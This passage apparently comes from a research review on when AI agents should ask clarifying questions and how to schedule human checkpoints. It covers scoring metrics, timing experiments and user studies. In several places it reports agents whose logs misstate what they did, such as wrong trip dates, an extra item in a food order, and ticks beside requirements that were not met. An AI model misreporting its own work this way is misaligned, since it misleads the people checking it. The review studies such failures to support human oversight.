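Unlike *Ambig-SWE*, HiL-Bench has no complete tasks, since every task has at least three blockers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes complete tasks and scores each task as a whole. Precision is the share of the tasks the agent asked about that were underspecified, and recall is the share of the underspecified tasks that it asked about, so a question on a complete task lowers precision. But the agent gets full credit for asking any question on an underspecified task, even a useless one, so a good test would also need scores like HiL-Bench's.

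*Repeated questions.* Suppose an agent asks eight questions, four of which uncover blockers, so its precision is 50%. If it then asks the four good ones again in different words, its precision either falls to 4/12 or rises to 8/12, depending on whether the repeats count as relevant. The formula *T*/*n* gives the lower number. Scale Labs defines precision as the share of questions that target real blockers, which taken literally gives the higher one, and doesn't say how the benchmark treats repeats. (The reward that HiL-Bench's designers use for training agents does deduct points for them.) *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which also uses Ask-F1, counts every question that matches a requirement the agent has covered, so repeating a good question raises the score even though it would probably annoy the user. A scorer can fix this by counting a question as relevant only if it uncovers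 something new.

An agent can ask the right question and still fail to use the answer. *FDE-Bench* tests agents on 49 real customer projects, such as planning deliveries or restocking shops, using requirements that engineers originally had to draw out of the customers. In one run, GPT-6 Astra asked whether a retailer had to use stock from the same city before buying from a supplier. Its plan then bought an item from a supplier while the local warehouse held 327 of them. The question earned full credit for recall, but the plan scored zero. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) measures this waste with two shares. Of the points at which a search agent asked something, it reports the share where the agent asked the right question and the share where it also got past the obstacle. Neither share counts the times an agent should have asked but didn't, so an agent that asks once and uses the answer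 well scores 100% on both.

*When the agent asks.* An agent that asks about customers with unpaid invoices at step 41, after deleting them, gets the same Ask-F1 as one that asks at step 12. Li and colleagues add two measures of timing: the share of all requirements that the agent covers in its first exchange with the user, and the average number of exchanges it takes to reach each requirement it covers. In the first exchange, the 18 combinations of model and software covered almost all the requirements they ever would, as we might expect, since they were told to clarify before starting work. But these measures count exchanges, not steps of work, so a first message sent at step 41 would still count as the first exchange.

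Ask-F1's most serious fault is that it ignores how much each blocker matters. Substituting the definitions of *P* and *R* gives Ask-F1 = 2*T*/(*n* + *B*), so every blocker adds the same amount to the score, whether it concerns a heading in the report or the permanent deletion of customers.

Suppose an agent's next question has a probability *h* of uncovering a new blocker. Its expected score after asking is 2(*T* + *h*)/(*n* + 1 + *B*), which is higher than its present score only if *h* is greater than *T*/(*n* + *B*), or half the present score. To maximize its score, an agent that already has 80% should therefore ask another question only if the question has more than a 40% chance of uncovering a new blocker. In the deletion job, a question with a 30% chance of revealing a rule that would save 600 minutes of work would save an average of 180 minutes and take 5, but asking it would lower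 that agent's expected Ask-F1.

### Counting the losses instead

A better score would add up what the user loses. For each blocker that the agent fails to resolve, it counts the loss *L* from getting that blocker wrong, and for each question it counts the cost *c* of answering:

total loss = (sum of *L* over the missed blockers) + *c* × *n*.

This assumes that the agent always guesses wrong when it doesn't ask, which is nearly true on HiL-Bench because its designers chose answers that nobody could guess. For ordinary gaps, the score should multiply each *L* by the probability of a wrong guess, as in the ask threshold.

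Suppose the deletion job has five blockers, and each question takes the employee 5 minutes. If the agent doesn't learn that customers with unpaid invoices must stay, staff will spend 600 minutes rebuilding records. Mistakes about the other four, which concern related systems and the contents of the report, would waste 30, 20, 10 and 10 minutes. An agent that asks nothing therefore wastes 670 minutes.

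We can put the total on a scale like Ask-F1's by dividing it by the loss from asking nothing and subtracting the result from 1. This **cost-weighted score** is 0 for an agent that does only as well as one that never asks, and negative for an agent whose questions take more time than they save.

Another measure is the agent's **regret**, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best available strategy. The best strategy here is to ask one question about each blocker, for a loss of 25 minutes.

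| Agent | Ask-F1 | Total loss (minutes) | Cost-weighted score | Regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 5 questions, misses a 10-minute detail of the report | 80% | 35 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Asks 5 questions, misses the rule on unpaid invoices | 80% | 625 | 0.07 | 600 |
| Asks 50 questions, misses a 10-minute detail of the report | 14.5% | 260 | 0.61 | 235 |
| Asks nothing | 0% | 670 | 0 | 645 |

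The top two agents have the same Ask-F1, but one of them deletes customers who owe the company money. That agent also scores far higher on Ask-F1 than the one that asks 50 questions, although it loses more than twice as much time. The total time lost probably understates how bad the 50-question agent is, since a real employee would stop answering long before the end. A scorer could give each question a larger penalty than the one before.

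Within one task, total loss and regret rank agents in the same order, because the best strategy is the same for all of them. The two measures differ across tasks. If a task has 20 blockers, even a perfect agent takes up 100 minutes of the employee's time. Total loss counts that time against the agent, while regret counts only the part that a better choice of questions would have avoided.

*L* is difficult to find for each blocker. People who write the tasks could estimate it, or researchers could withhold one answer at a time and measure how much worse the result gets. Li and colleagues did something similar on four of their projects, giving GPT-6 Astra random portions of the answers. Its average quality was 0.06 with no answers, 0.35 with half of them and 0.87 with all of them, on a scale where the engineers' own solution scores 1. The last quarter of the answers produced half the improvement.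 In one project, every run scored zero until the agent had more than half of the answers, and the score with all of them was 0.97. So the value of an answer can depend on which others the agent has, and a separate *L* for each blocker is only an approximation.

The same study gives little evidence on whether needless questions matter. Across its 18 combinations, those with higher recall delivered better work, while precision had no clear relation to quality. GPT-6 Astra had the best results with a recall of about 85% and a precision of only 38%. But the measure of quality doesn't include the customer's time, so needless questions could hardly have lowered it. Precision also varied only between 31% and 40%, so a relation would have been hard to detect.

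### Regret in practice

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on regret, but for conversations rather than long tasks. The model receives an ambiguous question or a vague product request, and a simulated user has one of several possible meanings in mind. The model may ask up to five questions before it answers, and it earns 1 point for settling on the right meaning. The benchmark then lowers this score for the amount of text the model produces and for faults such as asking questions that don't help distinguish the meanings or continuing to ask once the meaning is clear.

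Ta and colleagues compare each model with a planning program that follows the same rules and knows which distinctions separate the possible meanings. A model's regret is the program's average score minus the model's. They also divide regret by how much the program gains over making the best immediate guess. On this scale, 0 means the model does as well as the program, and 1 means it does no better than that guess.

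| Model | Right meaning | Questioning turns | Regret | Scaled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 5.23 | 8.75 |

A success rate can hide differences between models. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, which are no longer current, found the right meaning equally often. But Llama took nearly twice as many turns, and after the deductions it scored hardly better than if it had guessed at once.

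K2-Think's high regret is harder to interpret. It took about twice as many turns as Llama, but its penalty for text was 21 times as high, so most of its regret comes from how much it wrote rather than how often it asked. If much of that text was reasoning that the user would never read, the score counts computation as interaction. For an agent whose user is in a meeting, minutes of the user's time would be a better unit than words written.

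Every wrong answer in this benchmark also loses the same 1 point, so regret as Ta and colleagues calculate it, like Ask-F1, doesn't reflect that some mistakes do more harm than others. They acknowledge that high-stakes uses may call for different weights and more confirmation. The weights are easy to change, but building the planning program for a 60-step job would require someone to list every gap, the loss from each and the step at which the agent could first discover it. The designers of a benchmark like HiL-Bench could do this because they put the gaps there themselves, but nobody has such a list for a real request.

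## How long an answer stays useful during a task

How useful an answer is depends on what the agent has already done by the time it gets the answer. If the agent asks what "inactive" means at step 39 of the deletion job, the employee's answer can still save the accounts, but at step 41 the same answer would be too late because the accounts would be gone.

### Commitment

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues describe this with a quantity called **commitment**, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Let *C*(*t*) be the commitment after *t* actions, and *V*(0) the value of having the answer at the start. They argue that the value at time *t* has an upper limit:

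*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)),

because the agent can't undo actions it based on a guess. The answer may be worth less than the limit, since fitting it into half-finished work takes effort and can introduce new mistakes.

Suppose the agent spends the first 12 steps of the deletion job exploring, and every step from 13 to 40 depends on the definition of "inactive". Suppose also that the agent guesses the definition wrong. As before, redoing the list would take 10 minutes, and rebuilding the deleted records would take 600 minutes.

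| Answer arrives after | Commitment | Limit on its value (minutes) | What it really saves (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 12 | 0/12 = 0% | 600 | 600 |
| Step 20 | 8/20 = 40% | 360 | 597 |
| Step 39 | 27/39 = 69% | 185 | 590 |
| Step 40 | 28/40 = 70% | 180 | almost nothing |

The limit is much too low at step 39 and much too high at step 40 because commitment counts every action equally, even though the agent can redo a list in minutes but can't undo a permanent deletion. The measure can also move in the wrong direction. If the last 20 steps had nothing to do with the definition, commitment would fall to 28/60, or 47%, and the limit would rise to 320 minutes, although the accounts would still be permanently deleted.

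A better measure is the share of the possible loss that the agent can no longer avoid. In the deletion job, this share is under 2% at step 39 and nearly 100% at step 40. The agent can influence it by first doing the work that doesn't depend on the definition, such as finding out which other systems refer to the customer records. It can also write the definition as a single setting in a script, so that a different answer only requires changing the setting and running the script again.

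Counting actions still gives a rough idea of how an answer's usefulness should change over time for each of LHAW's four kinds of missing information (goals, context, inputs and constraints). Gulati and colleagues expected answers about goals and context to matter most at the start, because they shape nearly everything that follows. Answers about inputs should lose value more slowly, because only some steps use the data and the agent may find the right source by itself. An agent can break an unstated constraint without noticing, so a late answer about one may conflict with finished work.

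### Inserting the answer at fixed points

To test this, Gulati and colleagues removed the agent's tool for asking questions in 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks. Partway through each run, they inserted a message from the user containing the missing detail, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, based on the average number of actions each model had taken with complete instructions. The study also ran each task with complete instructions and with no answer, repeating every condition three times, for 6,048 runs in total. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025.

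The table gives pass@3 scores as fractions so they aren't confused with the timing percentages. A "pair" is one model working on one task.

| Missing information | No answer | Complete | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Atlas* | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 18 |
| Input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 28 |
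| Constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 23 |
| Context | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro* | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 21 |
| Input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 31 |
| Context | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 12 |
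| *TheAgentCompany* | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 65 |
| Input | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 50 |
| Constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The effect of timing was clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. An answer at 10% was almost as good as complete instructions, but by 70% it was no better than no answer. In one task, the user wanted CSV data for a spreadsheet, but the models, left to guess, produced JSON. When the answer came at 10%, the agent produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

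Answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas lost value more gradually, as predicted, from 0.46 at 10% to 0.25 at 90%.

These curves are based on few cases. With 18 pairs, the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means that 14 pairs succeeded at 10% and nine at 30%. The pairs also aren't independent, because several models worked on the same few tasks.

The MCP-Atlas tasks were short too, taking 6 to 20 actions when the agent had complete instructions, so the 10% message came after the first action, or after the second in the longest tasks. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% messages both came after the first action. The results are good evidence that an agent should know what it is meant to produce before it chooses an approach, but they don't show that a question about the goal of a 60-step job must come by step 6, when the agent in the deletion job would still be looking around.

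### Do late answers do harm?

Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that putting off any kind of clarification past the middle of a task makes performance worse than never asking. Their table has 22 scores for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a task. Of these, 12 are above the score with no answer, four are equal to it and six are below it. Three of those six are lower by only 0.01.

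On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer that arrived 90% of the way through the task was better than no answer for every kind of information. For missing goals, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.71. One likely reason is that an agent can usually edit code it has already written, so it loses little by learning late. But some of these tasks took only one action with complete instructions. In those tasks all five messages arrived after that action, which makes late answers look as good as early ones.

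The lower scores on MCP-Atlas are weak evidence of harm. For inputs, 7 of 28 pairs succeeded when the answer came 90% of the way through the task, compared with about nine expected at the success rate with no answer. The study's significance tests checked only whether an answer helped, not whether a late one hurt. They showed a reliable benefit only for goals and constraints, in tasks that agents could not do without the missing information, and only when the answer came no later than 30% of the way through. They showed no reliable benefit for inputs at any point, although, according to the abstract, those answers stay useful for about half the task.

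A late answer can do harm in individual cases. In one office task, the agent didn't know that all figures in a budget report had to be in thousands. When it learned this halfway through, it tried to rescale the figures it had already written, which sometimes caused rounding errors and inconsistent formatting. Such runs could score lower on partial progress than runs in which the agent never learned the rule.

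Other rows provide little evidence about timing. On TheAgentCompany, no run with a missing constraint succeeded under any condition, and complete instructions raised the score for missing goals only from 0.12 to 0.20. On MCP-Atlas, agents with complete instructions solved only 12% of the constraint tasks. Pu and colleagues chose the underlying tasks because models could do them, and reported success rates of 87% to 100% for the same three models across their MCP-Atlas set. Something other than missing information must have caused most of the failures on the MCP-Atlas constraint tasks, perhaps a difference in grading or in the software that ran the agents.

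Gulati and colleagues also argue that the effects of timing come from the tasks and not the models, because different models' scores were strongly correlated (between 0.78 and 0.87 on TheAgentCompany, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But if two models solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, their scores would be strongly correlated even if timing made no difference.

A late answer can waste work even when the agent eventually succeeds. Gulati and colleagues counted an action before the answer as wasted if it did not appear in the run with complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of wasted actions rose from zero when the answer came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. The share rose from 38.4% to 52.9% on MCP-Atlas, and the number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures are upper limits because they include reading that helped the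 agent understand the task.

### Other tests of late information

A larger test in *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that late answers kept most or all of their value. Agents got 165 incomplete tasks on working copies of websites, then received the missing detail at different points.

| Model | No answer | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
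| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |

Opus did better with later answers. It also took about one action fewer per task when it got an answer 60% of the way through than when it got none, so it was probably building on its earlier work rather than starting again. Many of these tasks involve finding information, so there is little to undo.

Agents still failed on many tasks after receiving the missing detail. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. The answer arrived in time, but in the failed run the agent didn't use it correctly. The agent left the old starting point in the route planner and reported times for the wrong journey. A successful run changed the starting point and recalculated both routes.

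Models can have this trouble before they take any action. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections while models were still reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. The models often treated the correction as suspect and continued with the original problem. Adding a short note that the user had provided the update fixed this on the easier mathematics tests, but not on the hardest one. With the note, one model's programming accuracy was about the same whether the correction came early or late. These were small open models, but the result suggests that better handling of new information can recover some of the value lost to delay.

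The agent can also do harm by committing to an answer too soon. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested older models in conversations where the user revealed a task piece by piece. The average score was 30.9 when a model first attempted an answer in the first 20% of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last 20%. The models chose when to answer, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap. Early attempts probably lower scores because they contain assumptions that clash with what the user says later.

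The most recent evidence favours settling the requirements before building. In *SWE-Clar*, the test based on Upwork jobs, Li and colleagues compared agents that had to finish asking questions before they wrote code with agents that could ask throughout. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the jobs when it had to ask first and 26% when it could ask throughout, and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13% respectively. Both models also answered questions about the requirements less accurately when they could ask throughout.

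Agents that could ask throughout the task did worse, even though they were also free to ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. The agents may instead have been less thorough at the start because they knew they could ask later. The comparison therefore tests two ways of organizing the work. Unlike the insertion experiment, it doesn't isolate the effect of an answer's age.

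### When models choose for themselves

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on seven incomplete office tasks from TheAgentCompany.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in those sessions | Average time of first question | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 1.7 | 43% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 1.0 | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – | not given |

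The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time, especially about goals. The models asked late, but we can't tell from these sessions how the delay affected their results. The evidence that answers about goals are useful only early in a task comes mainly from the short MCP-Atlas tasks. On TheAgentCompany, where the sessions took place, an answer about the goal made no clear difference at any point.

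The two sets of percentages also have different denominators. The insertion points are percentages of a run with complete instructions, while the times of the models' own questions are percentages of the session in which they asked. An agent that asks at action 10 of a 20-action session has asked at 50%, but if the same task takes 40 actions with complete instructions, action 10 is the 25% point in the insertion experiment.

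GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of sessions, and Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier" for that reason. That rate alone doesn't show that it asked too much, because every task was missing information, and the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the model to ask for it. The right rate may still be below 100%, since the model may have been able to fill some of the gaps itself.

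Pu and colleagues provide better evidence for the label. They had another model judge the questions, and it found excessive or unnecessary ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included any, the highest share among five models. It also found that GPT-5.2 had asked too little in 21% of those runs, so a model can ask needless questions and still miss the important ones.

How often a model asks also depends heavily on the test. Pu and colleagues used the same instruction about missing information and also took tasks from TheAgentCompany, but their choice of tasks and the surrounding software differed. They found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. Sonnet's rate was more than triple its rate in the other test, and it would be unwise to treat "never asks" as a fixed trait of Gemini 3 Flash.

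### Reasons to explore first

An agent at step 1 often doesn't know what to ask, even though that is the best time to ask if an answer can only lose value with time. Exploring may also answer the question for it. In one MCP-Atlas task, the user mentioned "the customer database" without saying which table held the customers. Agents eventually found the right table by listing the tables and looking at their columns. This work spared the user a question, although it was wasted by the study's measure.

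Exploration can also improve a question. In the example, the agent learns by step 12 that it can offer a choice between login and purchase dates. Other questions arise only during the task. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a system for long research tasks, points out that a source may show the original premise to be wrong, or the user may realize from the emerging report that its aim is wrong. The system's designers train the agent to accept new instructions during a run and keep whatever work is still valid.

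The scoring rules of published tests reflect this disagreement about timing. The judge used by Pu and colleagues marks a model down for asking three or more questions in the first 10% of a task without exploring, or for asking after the information was needed. On MCP-Atlas, however, answers about goals were most valuable in that first 10%. The judge found timing or strategy errors in at most 4% of any model's runs in which it asked questions.

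An agent can look through the existing files before asking questions and still ask them before it starts building. The agents that did better in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the client's files between questions, and were instructed to base their questions on what they found rather than open with a general questionnaire. Real clients also seem to settle details early. In the Upwork conversations behind the test, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, though the records don't show when the work began.

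An agent should therefore keep exploring while its actions are easy to undo, and ask before the possible loss rises sharply. In the deletion job, that could mean waiting until step 39. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent misread "inactive". Building the list before asking would then waste 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. But at step 39 the agent can show the employee some of the customers it is about to delete. If that raises the chance of a correct reply from 90% to 98%, it saves 0.08 × 600 = 48 minutes on average. Asking at step 12 as well would take another 5 minutes of the employee's time and save only about 2 minutes of rework.

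If the agent instead deletes each account as soon as it finds it, it should ask at step 12. The loss grows from step 13 onwards, and by step 39 only a record of the deleted accounts is left.

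## Where to place planned checkpoints

Suppose the agent settles what "inactive" means but then credits some payments to the wrong customers while building its list. Because it isn't uncertain about those payments, no ask threshold will make it stop. The employee could still catch the mistake at step 39 by recognizing a good customer on the list.

A checkpoint is a confirmation planned in advance. Unlike a clarification question, it is meant to catch errors the agent hasn't noticed. It is therefore better to decide when one is due by looking at the agent's record on similar steps and how much work an unnoticed error would spoil. The agent's confidence at that moment is a poor guide because it doesn't reflect errors the agent has missed.

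### How people look for an agent's mistakes

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise three commercial and open-source agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. On four of the five tasks, participants checked only the finished result. If it looked wrong, they usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Zhou and colleagues call these four stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

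The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the agent's list of actions gave 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

### Calculating when to stop

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a formula for the expected time a schedule takes. Each step has its own probability of success, and after one mistake everything that follows is wrong until the user corrects it. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

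*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *M*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *F* + *R*(*m*) + *M*(*m* − 1)],

summed over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, where

- *c* is the time the user takes to confirm the result at step *j*;
- *P* is the probability that all the steps since *i* are right;
- *Q*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one;
- *D*(*m*) is the time to inspect the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*;
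- *F* is the time to explain the correction;
- *R*(*m*) is the time to redo the steps from *m* to *j*;
- *M*(*i*) is the lowest expected time from step *i*, using the best choice of next checkpoint.

Zhou and colleagues leave out the agent's first run through the steps, because it takes the same time under any schedule. They also leave out *F* when they choose checkpoints, because the user has to explain each correction no matter when the error is found. Like Shaikh's calculation for handing over tasks, the program uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check.

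The end of their five-step example is short enough to work by hand. Steps 4 and 5 each succeed with probability 0.85, and it takes 1 unit of time to confirm a result, inspect a step or redo a step. Once the user has verified step 4, only the final check remains. If step 5 is wrong, the user inspects it, the agent redoes it, and they are back where they were:

*M*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *M*(4)), so *M*(4) = 1.3/0.85, or about 1.53.

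After step 3, the agent can either run to the end or stop at step 4 first. If it runs to the end, the first mistake may be at step 4 (one step to inspect, two to redo) or at step 5 (two to inspect, one to redo):

*T*(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + *M*(3)) + 0.85 × 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1.53).

If running to the end is the better choice, *M*(3) equals *T*(3, 5), and solving the equation gives about 2.39. Stopping at step 4 takes

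*T*(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39), or about 2.96.

The agent should therefore skip the stop. The same calculation for other success rates shows how the answer changes as agents improve.

| Success rate of each step | Run to the end | Stop at step 4 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.25 | 8.00 |
| 0.60 | 6.04 | 6.00 |
| 0.85 | 2.39 | 2.96 |
| 0.95 | 1.42 | 2.27 |
| 0.99 | 1.08 | 2.05 |

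The stop saves time only if each step succeeds less than about 62% of the time. At a 99% success rate, it adds nearly a whole unit of time because the user almost never finds anything to correct.

An early mistake can spoil more work in a longer task, so checkpoints remain worthwhile at higher success rates than in shorter tasks. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which confirming took 10 seconds, inspecting a step 3 seconds and redoing one 10 seconds. When each step had a success rate of 0.70 or less, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step. The number of checkpoints fell quickly as the rate rose above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the final check remained. About one task in seven would still contain a mistake at that rate, but checking only at the end would take less time on average than stopping along the way.

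Steps can differ in reliability. When Zhou and colleagues put four steps with a success rate of 0.75 among steps with rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the checkpoints in the schedule clustered around the less reliable steps. In the deletion job, that might mean checking more often while the agent matches payments to customers than while it writes the report.

The formula probably overestimates how long unreliable agents take. In the formula, a redone step is as likely to fail as it was the first time unless someone updates the probabilities, even though the user has just explained what went wrong.

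### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had a planted error in the same place.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time saved by checkpoints |
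|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Overall, checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had fewer steps to think about. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

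Checkpoints helped mainly when the error came early, reducing the time by about 29%. They reduced it by 2% when the error came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users also review the agent's plan before it begins, since many early errors come from misunderstood goals. This advice can't be derived from their formula, which is based on the assumption that nothing is wrong before the first step.

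The 13.54% probably overstates how much time a user would save, because every pair of trials compared contained an error. At the assumed success rates, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and in those the extra checks could only add time.

The study also counts the agent's running time as the user's time. Running time made up 78% of the total, and participants had no other work to do while they waited. (They may not have waited through all of it, since seven trials at the reported average would take 29 minutes but sessions lasted about 15.) For the employee in a meeting, a redone step takes little attention, but each checkpoint takes time to confirm and more time to get back into the discussion. In the simulations, the best checkpoints were further apart when confirming was slower or redoing was quicker. A schedule calculated for someone watching the screen would therefore interrupt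 the employee too often.

In the experiment, people tried only the calculated schedule and a single check at the end, so the results don't show whether the calculation beats a simple rule such as checking every four steps. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules with randomly placed checkpoints. The best of these took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule and had about the same number of checkpoints. When the steps are similar, choosing a sensible number of checkpoints seems to matter more than their exact positions.

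### Whether users spot the errors

The formula assumes that a user who checks the work can tell whether it is right. Once a checkpoint passes, the user never looks for errors before it. If the employee approves a bad list at step 39 and later notices a problem, a search from step 40 onward won't find the cause.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge an agent's finished work. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all with some experience with agents, reviewed answers found by a web-browsing agent running GPT-5. Half the answers were wrong. Participants saw the usual log of actions and screenshots for some tasks, and for others a new display that also listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

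Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the log and 77% with the new display. When they correctly rejected an answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the log and 230 with the new display. But the published accuracy and confidence figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The higher accuracy came entirely from two right answers that they had wrongly rejected when using the log.

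Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the log. Each average comes from 11 judgements, so the size of the increase is uncertain. One possible reason is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. In an earlier study with the same system, one participant believed a log that listed three items in a food order when the browser showed two.

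A checkpoint that only summarizes the agent's own account of its work can therefore repeat any errors in that account. The employee will learn more from seeing 20 customers from the list with their last payments, taken directly from the database, than from a tick beside "All accounts verified".

Programmers also miss errors in code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the supplied tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). When they didn't fix it, 79% of the confidence ratings they gave were 4 or 5 out of 5.

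In most of these failures, participants had checked the work. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but produced evidence that could reveal the mistake in only 35, and in five of those they didn't realize what it meant. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Asking "Does this look right?" at a checkpoint encourages checks like rerunning the example. Dissanayake and colleagues propose pointing users to requirements that nobody has tested, though they haven't tried this.

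Participants' vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when the previous task had no errors. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a checkpoint with no errors makes users less likely to catch an error at the next one, and the formula doesn't account for this. The problem would be worse with more reliable agents, since most of their checkpoints would have no errors.

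People may do better where they know something the agents don't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who corrected which errors in three real experiments. The human detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by one group of agents, though other agents may have caught some first. Agents often found problems through code and logs, while the human could judge whether the results made physical sense. Similarly, the employee is unlikely to find a faulty database query but quite likely to recognize an important customer.

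A checkpoint is worth much less when the user often misses errors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the list contains an error the agent hasn't noticed, and checking it takes the employee 5 minutes. If the error would take 10 minutes to correct before the deletion but 60 minutes to repair afterward, an employee who always spots it saves an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes. One who spots it 39% of the time saves about 4 minutes, which is less than the check takes. If the repair would take 600 minutes, even the less observant employee saves about 46. Imperfect checking is therefore a reason to drop minor checkpoints but keep the one before the deletion.

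### Waiting for the reply or carrying on

A *blocking* checkpoint stops the agent until the user replies. A *non-blocking* checkpoint lets the agent send its work for checking and carry on with something else. Zhou and colleagues' formula covers only blocking checkpoints and assumes that the user is available to reply.

An agent that shuts down while it waits uses little computing power. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can wait a month using only the storage its records need. Resuming is harder, because the agent's history may be long and easy to misread, and rereading it may take a lot of computing power. The agent therefore writes down what it is waiting for and what it will do when that arrives, since a vague note such as "waiting for the thing" won't help it resume.

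The delay to the job is a bigger problem. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a team of agents works alongside a person. When four of the researchers tried it informally, they could pause the agents while they made a decision, but the whole team then worked at human speed. Without a pause, another agent with enough authority sometimes settled the matter before the person had answered. The paper suggests several compromises, including waiting only before irreversible actions and letting another authorized member decide after a time limit. The informal trials don't show which compromise works best.

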